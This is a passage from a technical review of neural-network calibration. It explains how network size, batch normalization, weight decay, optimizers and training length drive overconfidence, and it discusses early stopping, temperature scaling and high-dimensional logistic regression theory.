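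*It Is Likely That Your Loss Should be a Likelihood* (2020) reports a similar result for width in regression, where a network predicts a number and an error range. Calibration error grew with the width of a network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data. The wider networks could overfit the training data, so they underestimated their errors.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, provide a way to separate size from fit. They start from an inequality that always holds:

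$$\text{Test ECE} \;\le\; \text{Train ECE} + |\text{Test ECE} - \text{Train ECE}|$$

They then make two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy. The first is that training ECE is usually close to zero, even when the network makes many mistakes on the training set. This is plausible because a network that is overconfident on its training data can usually lower its loss by shrinking its logits. The second is that the difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the generalization gap, which is the difference between test and training error. Together, the claims imply that test ECE is at most about as large as the generalization gap.

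If a small network is wrong on 40% of its training examples and 45% of its test examples, its test ECE should be no more than about 5%. A large network with zero training error and 25% test error is much more accurate, but its test ECE could be as high as 25%.

In the most informative experiment, Carrell and colleagues trained a small vision transformer (an image network that uses the transformer design instead of convolutions) to distinguish cars from trucks. One run used the same 10,000 images 100 times, and the other used a million different images once each. With repeated images, the network eventually fit its training set, and its test ECE rose until it was close to its test error. With new images, test ECE stayed at or below about 5%, even early in training when test error was still high. Depth and width were identical in both runs, so size alone does not make a network overconfident.

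The researchers also trained several other designs, including ResNets, DenseNets and networks without convolutions, on the repeated images. The difference between test and training ECE stayed below the generalization gap throughout training for every design. The researchers do not claim that this always happens. The generalization gap is also only an upper bound, so a network with a large gap can still be well calibrated.

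Tao and colleagues tested width on a much larger scale. Their networks included 32,768 that shared one basic design and differed only in the number of filters at five positions, with eight options from 8 to 64 at each. They trained each one for 90 epochs (passes through the training set). On CIFAR-10, calibration worsened and then improved as the networks grew. On ImageNet16-120, a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes, it steadily worsened. When they widened all five positions together, ECE changed only modestly on CIFAR-10 but rose from 3% to 8% on ImageNet16-120.

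The generalization gap could explain this difference. Once a network fits its whole training set, extra width cannot improve its training accuracy but may still improve its test accuracy, which narrows the gap. This may happen to the wider networks on CIFAR-10. On the harder dataset, extra width may still help the networks fit their training images. Checking this explanation would require each network's training error.

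Tao and colleagues suggest that earlier work linked size to poor calibration because researchers tend to ignore small networks with low accuracy, and so overlook the ones that are also poorly calibrated. This is a fair criticism of comparisons between published networks, but it applies less to the experiments of Guo and colleagues, who varied the depth and width of one design and found a substantial rise in ECE. Tao and colleagues' widest networks also had only 64 filters per layer, the number Guo and colleagues used throughout their depth experiment.

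Tao and colleagues also ranked 6,466 networks with different internal connections by ECE on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120. The CIFAR-10 ranking had little correlation with the CIFAR-100 ranking, although the researchers describe the images as the same. It had no correlation with the ImageNet16-120 ranking, and the correlation was negative among the 1,000 most accurate networks. The rankings should agree better if a design feature caused overconfidence regardless of the data.

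The best-supported conclusion is that depth and width affect calibration mainly by making the training set easier to fit. They matter most when the network is large enough to memorize its training examples but still makes many errors on new ones, as on CIFAR-100.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization keeps the values inside a network on a similar scale during training. For each unit in a layer, it takes the unit's value $u$ on every example in the current batch, subtracts the batch mean $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $s$. It then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$:

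$$\hat{u} = \gamma\,\frac{u - \mu}{s} + \beta$$

Batch normalization makes deep networks easier to train and helped make designs such as ResNet and DenseNet practical. When Guo and colleagues added it to a six-layer network, calibration got worse at both low and high learning rates (the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step). They say it is difficult to pinpoint how batch normalization affects a network's final predictions.

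Batch normalization probably affects calibration indirectly. It speeds up optimization, so a network can fit its training set more closely in the same number of steps. It also reduces the need for other regularization, and Guo and colleagues note that developers began to use less weight decay as a result. A better test of this explanation would train networks with and without batch normalization to the same training loss and then compare their calibration. Comparing them after the same number of steps does not test it.

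The effect also depends on where the normalization takes place. *Improving Model Accuracy for Imbalanced Image Classification Tasks* (2020) added a batch normalization layer just before the softmax in a convolutional network. The network was trained to recognize unhealthy examples in a dataset where one class was much more common than the other. With the extra layer, it had a much lower ECE and a lower Brier score than without it. For two images that the original network misclassified, the predicted probability of "unhealthy" rose from 0.11 to 0.51 and from 0.15 to 0.64.

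Normalizing the final layer controls the logits directly. Before the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift are applied, each logit has mean zero and standard deviation one across the batch. If a typical example has logits of 1 and −1, its confidence is 0.88. The network can still become more confident by increasing $\gamma$, but simply enlarging the weights that feed into the layer has no such effect, because the normalization cancels any change in their overall size. Normalization in the hidden layers does not limit the logits in this way, since the last layer's weights come after it and can grow freely.

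The two findings are compatible. At the end of a network, batch normalization can reduce confidence independently of how easy the training set is to fit. In the hidden layers, it probably increases overconfidence by making fitting easier, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for depth and width. The imbalanced task also complicates the comparison, because batch normalization at the end of the network may have improved calibration by correcting a bias against the rare class.

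### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss, usually $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. It was once the main form of regularization for neural networks. According to Guo and colleagues, the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used a tenth as much weight decay as networks from previous years.

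In their experiment with the 110-layer ResNet, accuracy peaked at a moderate amount of weight decay, while ECE kept falling well beyond that point. ECE rose slightly at the strongest settings, and the researchers suggest this may be because so much weight decay interferes with optimization.

Some of this benefit could come from a smaller generalization gap. Strong weight decay can prevent a network from fitting all of its training examples, which raises its training error. If its test error rises by less, the gap shrinks. This would explain how calibration can improve while accuracy gets worse.

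But weight decay can also reduce confidence when the network still classifies every training example correctly. Consider a classifier for two classes with a single weight $w$, and suppose that its margin on every training example is exactly $w$. It is right on all of them whenever $w$ is positive. The loss to minimize is

$$\log(1 + e^{-w}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

Without the penalty, increasing $w$ always lowers the loss, so the confidence approaches 1. With the penalty, the best $w$ is the one at which

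$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w}} = \lambda w$$

The confidence is 0.995 with a $\lambda$ of 0.001, 0.97 with 0.01, and 0.84 with 0.1, although the training accuracy is 100% in all three cases. If the classifier is right on 90% of new examples, it is overconfident at the first two settings and underconfident at the third. Underconfidence could therefore be another reason for the small rise in ECE at the end of the experiment by Guo and colleagues, since ECE does not distinguish it from overconfidence.

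Batch normalization makes the effect of weight decay on the logits harder to predict. When batch normalization follows a layer, shrinking all of the layer's weights by the same factor leaves the normalized output unchanged, because the mean and standard deviation shrink by that factor too. Weight decay therefore cannot lower the logits just by shrinking that layer's weights. It can still lower them by shrinking the weights in the last layer of a ResNet, which has no normalization after it, or the learned scales in batch normalization, if the penalty includes them.

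Carrell and colleagues provide little evidence about this direct effect because they used no weight decay for ResNet, AlexNet and DenseNet and very little for the other designs. Their claim that training ECE is close to zero should fail when weight decay is strong, as it does in the example with $\lambda$ = 0.1, where the training ECE is 16%.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) includes two more useful settings, both of which combine weight decay with SAM, an optimizer explained in the next part of this section. In one setting, the test error and the generalization gap were both 16.4%, and the test ECE was 7.2%. In the other, the error and the gap were both 12.6%, and the ECE was 3.6%. Since the gap equaled the test error in each setting, the networks fit their training labels almost perfectly, yet their ECE was less than half of the ceiling set by their test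 error. We would expect this if regularization limits confidence directly, but SAM may be responsible for some or all of the effect.

Of the four factors, weight decay has the clearest reason to affect calibration on its own. It can make the training set harder to fit, and it also discourages large logits once the network has fit the training set. No experiment described here measures how much each effect contributes.

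### Curvature, margins and the optimizer

The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, can also change how confident a network becomes. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* studies this effect through curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Its main measure, Gauss–Newton sharpness, approximates the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. When sharpness is low, the loss is relatively flat around the current weights.

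In a small network with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness and ECE were both low at the start of training, rose together and later fell together on the training data. Their average correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the optimizer.

Much of this connection follows from the margin. Suppose that the network classifies every training example correctly, so that all margins are positive. Accuracy is then 1 in every bin, and the ECE is simply the average of $1 - p_y$, the probability given to the wrong classes. For one example with margin $m$, let $S = \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j - z_y}$. Then

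$$1 - p_y = \frac{S}{1+S}$$

The largest of the $K-1$ terms in $S$ is $e^{-m}$, so $S$ lies between $e^{-m}$ and $(K-1)e^{-m}$. Since $m$ is positive, $1+S$ is at most $K$. Averaging over the training set gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{mean}(e^{-m}) \;\le\; \text{Train ECE} \;\le\; (K-1)\,\mathrm{mean}(e^{-m})$$

With ten classes and a margin of 10 on every example, the training ECE is at most 0.04%. As the margins grow, it approaches zero.

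Sharpness falls for a related reason. The Gauss–Newton matrix multiplies the sensitivity of the logits to the weights by a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. With two classes, this factor is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. Sharpness therefore falls as the network grows more confident on its training data, unless the logits become much more sensitive to the weights. This means a network can have a flat loss and still be severely overconfident on new data.

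The researchers compared several optimizers to test whether flatness itself improves calibration. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) finds nearby weights that increase the loss and then reduces the loss there, which leads it to flatter regions. It kept sharpness low, but training ECE changed much as it did with ordinary gradient descent. Muon evens out the size of updates across directions, and BulkSGD removes the directions of highest curvature from each update. With both, training ECE peaked lower and then fell faster, even though neither stayed in consistently flat regions. The researchers conclude that avoiding large steps in steep directions matters more for calibration on the training data than reaching a flat region.

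These results do not hold reliably on test data. The correlation between test ECE and sharpness was at least 0.96 with gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and SAM, but only 0.15 with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, and −0.10 with Muon. The correlation was negative for Muon because it was overconfident on test data despite its near-zero training ECE. The researchers attribute this overconfidence to test examples near the boundary between classes.

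Their theory also gives an upper bound on test ECE, $(K-1)$ times the average of $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is now the smallest margin within a small distance of each input. A misclassified example has a negative margin, so it contributes more than 1 to this average. With ten classes and an error rate of 20%, the bound is at least 180%, but ECE can never exceed 100%. The bound therefore gives no information about test calibration for networks with error rates like those in their experiments. The researchers say they do not claim the bounds are tight.

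A second experiment trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with each of four optimizers and reported results from the step with the best validation performance. The last column divides ECE by the error rate:

| Optimizer | Test error | Test ECE | ECE ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 24.8% | 8.1% | 0.33 |
| AdamW | 19.3% | 6.1% | 0.32 |
| Muon | 19.7% | 6.5% | 0.33 |
| SAM | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.13 |

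Muon's ECE here is lower than SGD's and almost the same as AdamW's, and all three networks have an ECE of about a third of their error rate. Choosing the best validation step may have hidden overconfidence that develops later in training. Even so, the evidence that Muon is especially prone to overconfidence comes mainly from the small network. The proposed mechanism for this overconfidence, large margins on the training data, is a more extreme form of the process that Guo and colleagues describe for large networks.

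SAM stands out more than Muon. Its network is the most accurate, and its ECE is also much lower relative to its error, so better accuracy alone does not explain the difference. Flatness may not explain it either. In the two settings from *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, the networks with the lower ECE were sharper on all three measures, including one that was about 12 times higher. The settings may differ in other ways that affect sharpness, but *Too Sharp, Too Sure* also cites work by Mason-Williams and colleagues (2024) in which curvature did not reliably predict calibration across network designs, regularization methods and optimizers.

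Adding two terms to the loss improved test calibration. One penalizes changes in the predicted probabilities when an adversary slightly alters the input, and the other penalizes margins that change quickly with the input. With both terms, the ECE of the Muon-trained ResNet-20 fell from 6.5% to 1.9%, and its accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.7%. Either term alone reduced its ECE only to about 5%. With SAM, both terms together reduced ECE only from 2.0% to 1.7%. Large margins on the training images are thus not enough for good calibration on new ones, and a network may also need large margins on similar images.

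## How log-likelihood overfits while accuracy still improves

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margins grow, even after the network classifies every training example correctly, so training produces large margins. This growth also makes the network more confident in its mistakes on new data, which can worsen the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test data. Test accuracy can still stay the same or improve, because it depends only on which logit is largest.

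### Why the logits keep growing

For an example with label $y$, cross-entropy equals $-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to any logit $z_k$ is the predicted probability minus the label:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

The last term is 1 for the observed class and 0 for every other class. The earlier example had logits of 4, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the label is class 1, the derivatives are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two, even though the prediction is already right. If the label is class 2, the derivatives are 0.936, −0.953 and 0.017, and the derivative for the observed class is about 15 times as large in magnitude as when the label is class 1.

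Misclassified examples dominate the gradient until the network has corrected most of them. After that, correctly classified examples still contribute a small gradient, which never reaches zero because finite logits never give a probability of exactly 1. For example, doubling the logits from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 lowers the loss on a correct prediction from 0.07 to 0.003, and doubling them again lowers it further.

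One easy way to enlarge all the training logits is to enlarge the weights of the last layer. Test examples don't contribute to the gradient, but they pass through the same weights, so their logits grow too, even when the wrong class has the largest logit.

### A binary example

Consider a classifier for two classes that has the same margin $m$ on every training example. On test data, 90% of the examples have margin $m$ and 10% have margin $-m$. The classifier is right on 90% of them for any positive $m$, and its confidence is always $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Its test NLL is

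$$0.9\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{m}) \;=\; \log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1\,m$$

The first term on the right equals the training loss, which falls towards zero as $m$ grows. The second term is the extra loss from the mistakes, which grows in proportion to $m$. Their sum is lowest where $1/(1+e^m) = 0.1$, which gives $m = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$ and a confidence of exactly 0.9.

| Margin | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on a test mistake | Test NLL | Test ECE |
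|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.413 | 0.169 |
| 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.507 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.000 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

At a margin of 1, the classifier is underconfident, and increasing the margin lowers both the training and test loss. Beyond a margin of 2.20, the training loss can fall by only 0.105 more, but the loss on each test mistake can grow without limit. At a margin of 5, the test NLL is higher than at a margin of 1, though the accuracy is the same.

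The NLL can get worse even if the accuracy improves. Suppose the classifier gets 92% of the test examples right by the time the margin reaches 5. Its test NLL is then 0.407, worse than the 0.325 it had at 90% accuracy and a margin of 2.20. At a margin of 5, its error rate would have to fall to 6.4% to bring the NLL back to 0.325.

### Growth and direction on separable data

A training set is separable for a given kind of model if some setting of the weights gives every example a positive margin. For a linear classifier, doubling these weights doubles every margin, which lowers the loss on every example. No finite weights can therefore minimize the loss, and training can keep lowering it forever by making the weights larger.

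The same holds for many deep networks. In a network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Networks with this property are called homogeneous. With three layers, increasing the weights by 10% increases the margins by 33%. Batch normalization cancels the scale of the layers before it, but the last layer's weights can still grow.

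The growth is slow, because the gradient shrinks as the margins rise. In the binary example, let the margin be the classifier's only weight, and let $t$ be the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. With small steps, the margin follows

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m + e^{m} = t + 1$$

if it starts from zero. The margin reaches 2.20, where the test NLL is lowest, at a $t$ of about 10. It reaches 5 at about 152 and 10 at about 22,000. In the long run it grows like the logarithm of the training time. A network can therefore pass its best test NLL early and then spend most of its training becoming overconfident.

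The direction of the weights also changes, which can help accuracy. For example, if a linear classifier with weights $(a, b)$ has two training examples of class 1, at (1, 0) and (0, 2), their margins are $a$ and $2b$. Starting from zero, training first moves the weights in the direction (1, 2). With the weights rescaled to length 1, the smaller margin is 0.45. The second example soon has the larger margin and contributes less to the gradient, so the first one catches up. For large training time $t$, the margins are about $\ln(t/2)$ and $\ln(2t)$. Both grow without limit, but their difference settles at $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, so the weights slowly turn towards the direction (2, 1), where the two margins are equal. At length 1, the smaller margin is then 0.89, the largest value any direction allows.

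This tendency is called an implicit bias of gradient descent because the loss has no explicit term for the smallest margin at a fixed length. It arises because the examples with the smallest margins supply almost all of the gradient once the model fits the others well. A deep network may have many directions that separate the data, and this argument does not show that training finds the best one. But it suggests how the predictions can keep changing, and perhaps improving, long after training accuracy reaches 100%.

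### What the training curves show

Guo and colleagues observed this divergence in a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth, trained on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at epoch 250, test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. For the rest of training, the network overfitted to NLL, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They conclude that the network learns to classify better but its probabilities get worse as a result, and that overfitting in large networks appears in the probabilities rather than in the error rate.

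Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, examined which test examples account for the rise in test NLL. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy for 350 epochs, dividing the learning rate by 10 after epochs 150 and 250. After epoch 150, test NLL and test ECE both rose markedly. The average NLL of correctly classified test images kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The network grew more confident on both groups, concentrating its predicted probability more on one class.

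By epoch 300, the network classified every training image correctly. Between epochs 300 and 350, its confidence on some of these images still rose from lower bins into the highest one, which covers confidences above 0.96.

Some of the rise in NLL among misclassified images may be a selection effect. As the network learns to classify the easier ones correctly, they leave the group, and the images that remain are probably the hardest. But selection cannot explain the rise in NLL over the whole test set, which contains the same images throughout training.

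By the end of training, the network assigned a confidence above 99% to about 96% of the test images, and 96.7% of those predictions were right. Its overall error rate was about 5%, so nearly two thirds of its mistakes had a confidence above 99%. The test NLL was 0.41. If the mistakes account for almost all of it, the average loss on a mistake is about 8, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.0003 for the true class. Temperature scaling cut the NLL to 0.20, so about half of it came from logits that were too large.

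Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to growing weights, and illustrate this with a logistic regression with two weights, trained on 4,000 points after flipping 10% of the labels. With cross-entropy, the weights became much larger than with the alternative loss, and almost all of the misclassified test points had a confidence above 90%. This is weaker evidence than the results for the ResNet. The flipped labels prevent the classifier from fitting every point, so the weights have a finite optimum. Because nobody can predict which labels were flipped, a perfectly calibrated classifier would also be about 90% confident on most of the misclassified points. High confidence on mistakes is a sign of overconfidence only if there are more mistakes than the confidence implies.

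### When the outcomes themselves are uncertain

A photograph in CIFAR-10 nearly always has one correct label. By contrast, Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Probability Estimation*, studied problems where the outcome is partly random even when the input is fully known, such as whether a patient will survive for five years. To test networks against known probabilities, they built a dataset of face photographs and randomly decided whether each person had an imaginary disease, with a probability based on age.

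A network trained on one fixed set of outcomes was well calibrated at first, but it later memorized the outcomes, and its predicted probabilities collapsed to 0 or 1. In a second experiment, the researchers drew new outcomes from the true probabilities at every epoch, and the network stayed well calibrated. Both networks minimized cross-entropy, so the collapse requires repeated training on the same outcomes, and long training with this loss is not enough to cause it.

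Liu and colleagues also prove that this happens in a linear model. The inputs have $d$ independent, normally distributed features, and each label is 0 or 1 with a probability given by a logistic function of the features. The classifier is a logistic regression, so it can represent the true probabilities exactly. When $d$ and the number of examples $n$ are both large, the squared error of the predicted probabilities falls steadily during the first steps of gradient descent. If the ratio $d/n$ is above a certain threshold, further training eventually makes the classifier predict only probabilities of 0 and 1.

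A linear classifier with many features can separate labels that are partly random. With at least as many features as examples, it can fit almost any set of labels. The weights then grow without bound even though the true weights are finite. The theorem does not guarantee good calibration below the threshold, and models that cannot fit all their training labels may be overconfident for other reasons.

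### The calibration generalization gap

A network that is equally confident on its training and test data but more accurate on the training data cannot be calibrated on both. In the binary example, a confidence of 90% is right for the test set, where the accuracy is 90%, but 10 points too low for the training set, where the accuracy is 100%. Training raises the confidence because it fits only the training set.

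Carrell and colleagues call the difference between test ECE and training ECE the "calibration generalization gap". At a margin of 5, the classifier in the example has a training ECE of 0.7% and a test ECE of 9.3%, a gap of 8.7 points. This fits their claim that the calibration gap is no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, which is 10 points here. Real networks can have a smaller calibration gap than the example because they are often less confident on new inputs than on training inputs.

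When their small vision transformer was trained on repeated images, training and test ECE were both below 5% for roughly the first 1,000 batches, although test error was above 20% for part of that time. By batch 992, most test predictions had a confidence of 0.9 or more, and test ECE had begun to rise while test error was still falling. By batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were close to zero, and test ECE was close to test error.

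Carrell and colleagues note that, with unlimited training time, the test ECE of a network that fits its whole training set converges to its test error. An overconfident network's ECE can be no higher than its error rate, and it reaches that limit as the network's confidence on every test example approaches 100%.

Some language models come very close to this ceiling after fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a specific task. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on three sets of multiple-choice science questions. With ordinary cross-entropy, the results were:

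| Question set | Test error | Test ECE | ECE ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 18.7% | 17.2% | 0.92 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.2% | 6.5% | 0.91 |
| SciQ | 6.6% | 6.4% | 0.97 |

The model was wrong on almost one in five ARC-Challenge questions, yet its average confidence must have been about 98% or higher. The training set has only 1,119 examples, so such a large model can easily fit it.

### Why early stopping is only a partial remedy

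If calibration is good early and gets worse later, an obvious remedy is to stop training early. The usual method is to keep the network from the epoch with the lowest validation NLL. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They compared the final network with the networks that had the best ECE, NLL and error on the validation set:

| Network kept | Epoch | Test error | Test ECE | ECE ÷ error |
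|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 1.69% | 0.23 |
| Lowest validation NLL | 153 | 6.69% | 2.28% | 0.34 |
| Lowest validation error | 344 | 5.00% | 4.46% | 0.89 |
| Final network | 350 | 4.95% | 4.35% | 0.88 |

Stopping training at the lowest NLL almost halves the ECE, but the network makes 35% more mistakes than the final one. It is still overconfident, and its ECE is higher than it was two epochs earlier. No row in the table has both the best accuracy and the best calibration.

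The two early networks come from the first three epochs after the learning rate cut at epoch 150. Stopping there gives up most of the benefit of the lower rate, which reduced the error to below 5%. The early convolutional networks that Xie and colleagues selected also coincide with the first learning rate cut, at epoch 60 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at epoch 40 on a reduced version of ImageNet.

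A network can become overconfident without a sudden cut in its learning rate. A lower learning rate lets the network fit its training data more closely, so a cut probably speeds up the process. But Carrell and colleagues trained their vision transformer at a constant learning rate, and its test ECE still rose. Xie and colleagues observed the same pattern in a vision transformer and in language models whose learning rates declined smoothly.

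Their study also shows that later training can add little accuracy. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on SciQ, its accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early step and a later one, while its ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7% and ECE from 2.4% to 3.1%. SciQ has only 1,000 validation questions and 1,000 test questions, so an increase of 0.4 points is four questions. With 20 bins, a perfectly calibrated model that answers 93% of 1,000 questions correctly could have an expected ECE of up to about 2.9%. The early ECE of Llama3-8B may therefore be mostly noise, but the later one is too high for that. Noise could also explain much of the smaller ECE increase for Qwen3-8B-Base.

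A more basic limitation of early stopping is that it picks a single point in training for both refinement and calibration, which are usually best at different points.

Berta and colleagues propose to separate them. After every epoch, one fits a temperature on the validation data and records the validation loss after temperature scaling, which serves as an estimate of the refinement term. One keeps the network for which this rescaled loss is lowest, and then applies temperature scaling to it. The binary example shows how the choice can differ:

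| Network | Accuracy | Margin | NLL | NLL with the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Later | 92% | 5 | 0.407 | 0.279 |

Berta and colleagues' method keeps the later network instead of the earlier one that ordinary early stopping would keep. The later network has higher accuracy, and dividing its logits by about 2 also makes its NLL lower than the earlier network's.

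They tested the method by training a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Applying temperature scaling to the network with the lowest validation loss improved the test NLL significantly. Choosing the network by its rescaled loss improved the test NLL further, and more consistently than choosing it by validation accuracy. The method also helped on most of 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows, but the results on smaller or easier datasets were noisy and unclear. The method relies on a single temperature to remove most of the calibration error, which the researchers say may work less well for models other than neural networks.

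The calibration and refinement terms can have different optima even without a training schedule. In their Gaussian model, Berta and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on large weights and found that the two terms reached their minimums at different strengths. A very simple model therefore has the same problem as a deep network, and tuning the penalty on validation loss leads to the same kind of compromise between them.

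Longer training does not always improve refinement. When outcomes are partly random, as in the survival problem, a network that memorizes them is learning noise, which probably makes it worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Temperature scaling cannot fix this because it leaves refinement unchanged. The case for early stopping is stronger for such problems, and Liu and colleagues found that early stopping gave relatively good calibration on their face photographs.

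Another option is to keep training but limit how far the confidence can rise. Liu and colleagues start from the early-stopped network and alternate between ordinary cross-entropy and a loss that replaces each label with the frequency of the outcome among examples with similar predictions. For instance, a patient in a group where 70% survive has a target of 0.7 instead of 0 or 1. This method outperformed existing ones on most of their measures.

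Xie and colleagues instead save a copy of the early network and start training again with two extra penalties. One applies when the new network's probabilities move away from the early network's. The other uses probabilities based on how close each example is, in the early network's representation, to the typical example of each class. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this reduced the ECE from 3.4% to 0.5%, while accuracy stayed at about 94.6%. On CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 9.2% to 1.3% and accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.7%. With a later network as the reference, the ECE was 2.1% on CIFAR-10 and 6.2% on CIFAR-100, so most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 depended on using an early network. These results suggest that a network can gain the accuracy of long training without the usual overconfidence.

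## Overconfidence in models with more data than parameters

The explanations so far mostly concern models flexible enough to fit their training labels almost perfectly. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove that less flexible models can be overconfident too. They study logistic regression, the simplest classifier trained with cross-entropy, when the labels come from a logistic model and there are many more examples than weights. Even under these favourable conditions, the fitted classifier is overconfident at every confidence level.

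### The theorem

Each input $x$ is a vector of $d$ independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. Its label is 1 with probability $\sigma(w_\star \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $w_\star$ is the vector of true weights. Training on $n$ examples, without a penalty on large weights, gives fitted weights $\hat{w}$, and the classifier outputs $\sigma(\hat{w} \cdot x)$. With unlimited data, $\hat{w}$ would equal $w_\star$, so the choice of model class does not cause the overconfidence.

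The calibration error at level $p$ is

$$\Delta_p = p - P\big(Y = 1 \mid \sigma(\hat{w}\cdot x) = p\big)$$

For $p$ above 0.5, a positive value means overconfidence. The results for $p$ below 0.5 follow by symmetry.

Bai and colleagues let $n$ and $d$ grow together, with the ratio $d/n$ fixed at some small value. For every $p$ between 0.5 and 1, $\Delta_p$ then converges to a positive number approximately proportional to $d/n$. Doubling the number of examples therefore roughly halves the error but does not change its sign. An earlier bound by Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) implied only that the average error is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and did not give its sign. With 100 examples per feature, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.1 and $d/n$ is 0.01.

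Textbook theory reaches a different result because it keeps $d$ fixed while $n$ grows. In that limit, $\sqrt{n}\,\Delta_p$ approaches a normal distribution centred on zero, so the classifier is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident at a given level. The two results are compatible because the random part of the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the systematic part shrinks like $d/n$. With 10 features and 10,000 examples, these are 0.01 and 0.001 (leaving out constants), so the sign of the error is mostly random. With 1,000 features and the same number of examples, the random part is still 0.01 but the systematic part is 0.1, so the systematic part mostly determines the sign.

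### Length and direction

The error has a closed form. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the fitted and the true weights. For normally distributed inputs, the true logit splits into a part that the fitted logit determines and a part that is independent of it:

$$w_\star \cdot x = \frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert\hat{w}\rVert}\cos\theta\;(\hat{w}\cdot x) + \lVert w_\star\rVert \sin\theta\; Z$$

Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable. When the classifier outputs $p$, its logit $\hat{w}\cdot x$ is $\sigma^{-1}(p)$, so

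$$\Delta_p = p - E_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert\hat{w}\rVert}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \lVert w_\star\rVert\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

If the fitted weights are too long, the first term inside $\sigma$ is too small, and the true probability is closer to 0.5 than the predicted one. If the weights point in the wrong direction, the cosine shrinks this term further and the $Z$ term appears. $Z$ averages to zero, but the logistic function flattens out above zero, so a negative $Z$ usually lowers the probability by more than a positive $Z$ of the same size raises it.

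Suppose the true weights have length 2, the fitted weights have length 2.2, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95, and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9, which is a logit of 2.20. Correcting for the length reduces the logit to 2.00, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Multiplying by the cosine reduces it to 1.90, or a probability of 0.87. The $Z$ term has a standard deviation of 0.62, and averaging over it gives a true probability of about 0.85. The classifier is overconfident by almost five points, even though its weights are only 10% too long and their direction is off by about 18 degrees.

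Even if its weights had the correct length of 2, the classifier would still be overconfident because of the error in their direction. When it stated a probability of 0.9, the true probability would be only about 0.875. With this error in direction, the classifier's 0.9 predictions would be correct only if its weights had length 1.78, which is shorter than the true weights.

Training without a penalty does not make this correction, because it chooses the length of the weight vector that best fits the training examples, which the classifier predicts better than new ones. The generalization gap therefore causes overconfidence even in a model that cannot memorize its data.

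### How far the weights are off

Bai and colleagues take the length and direction of the fitted weights from a theory developed by Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*. Statisticians often assume that logistic regression is reliable with at least five or ten examples per feature. Sur and Candès show that its estimates are far from unbiased in this range. Each fitted coefficient behaves like

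$$\hat{\beta}_j \approx \alpha\,\beta_j + s\,Z_j$$

where $\beta_j$ is the true coefficient, $\alpha$ is an inflation factor greater than 1, and $s$ is the size of the random error. Three equations determine $\alpha$, $s$ and a third, auxiliary quantity. The equations depend only on $d/n$ and the signal strength, which is the standard deviation of the true logit (and equals $\lVert w_\star\rVert$ in the model of Bai and colleagues).

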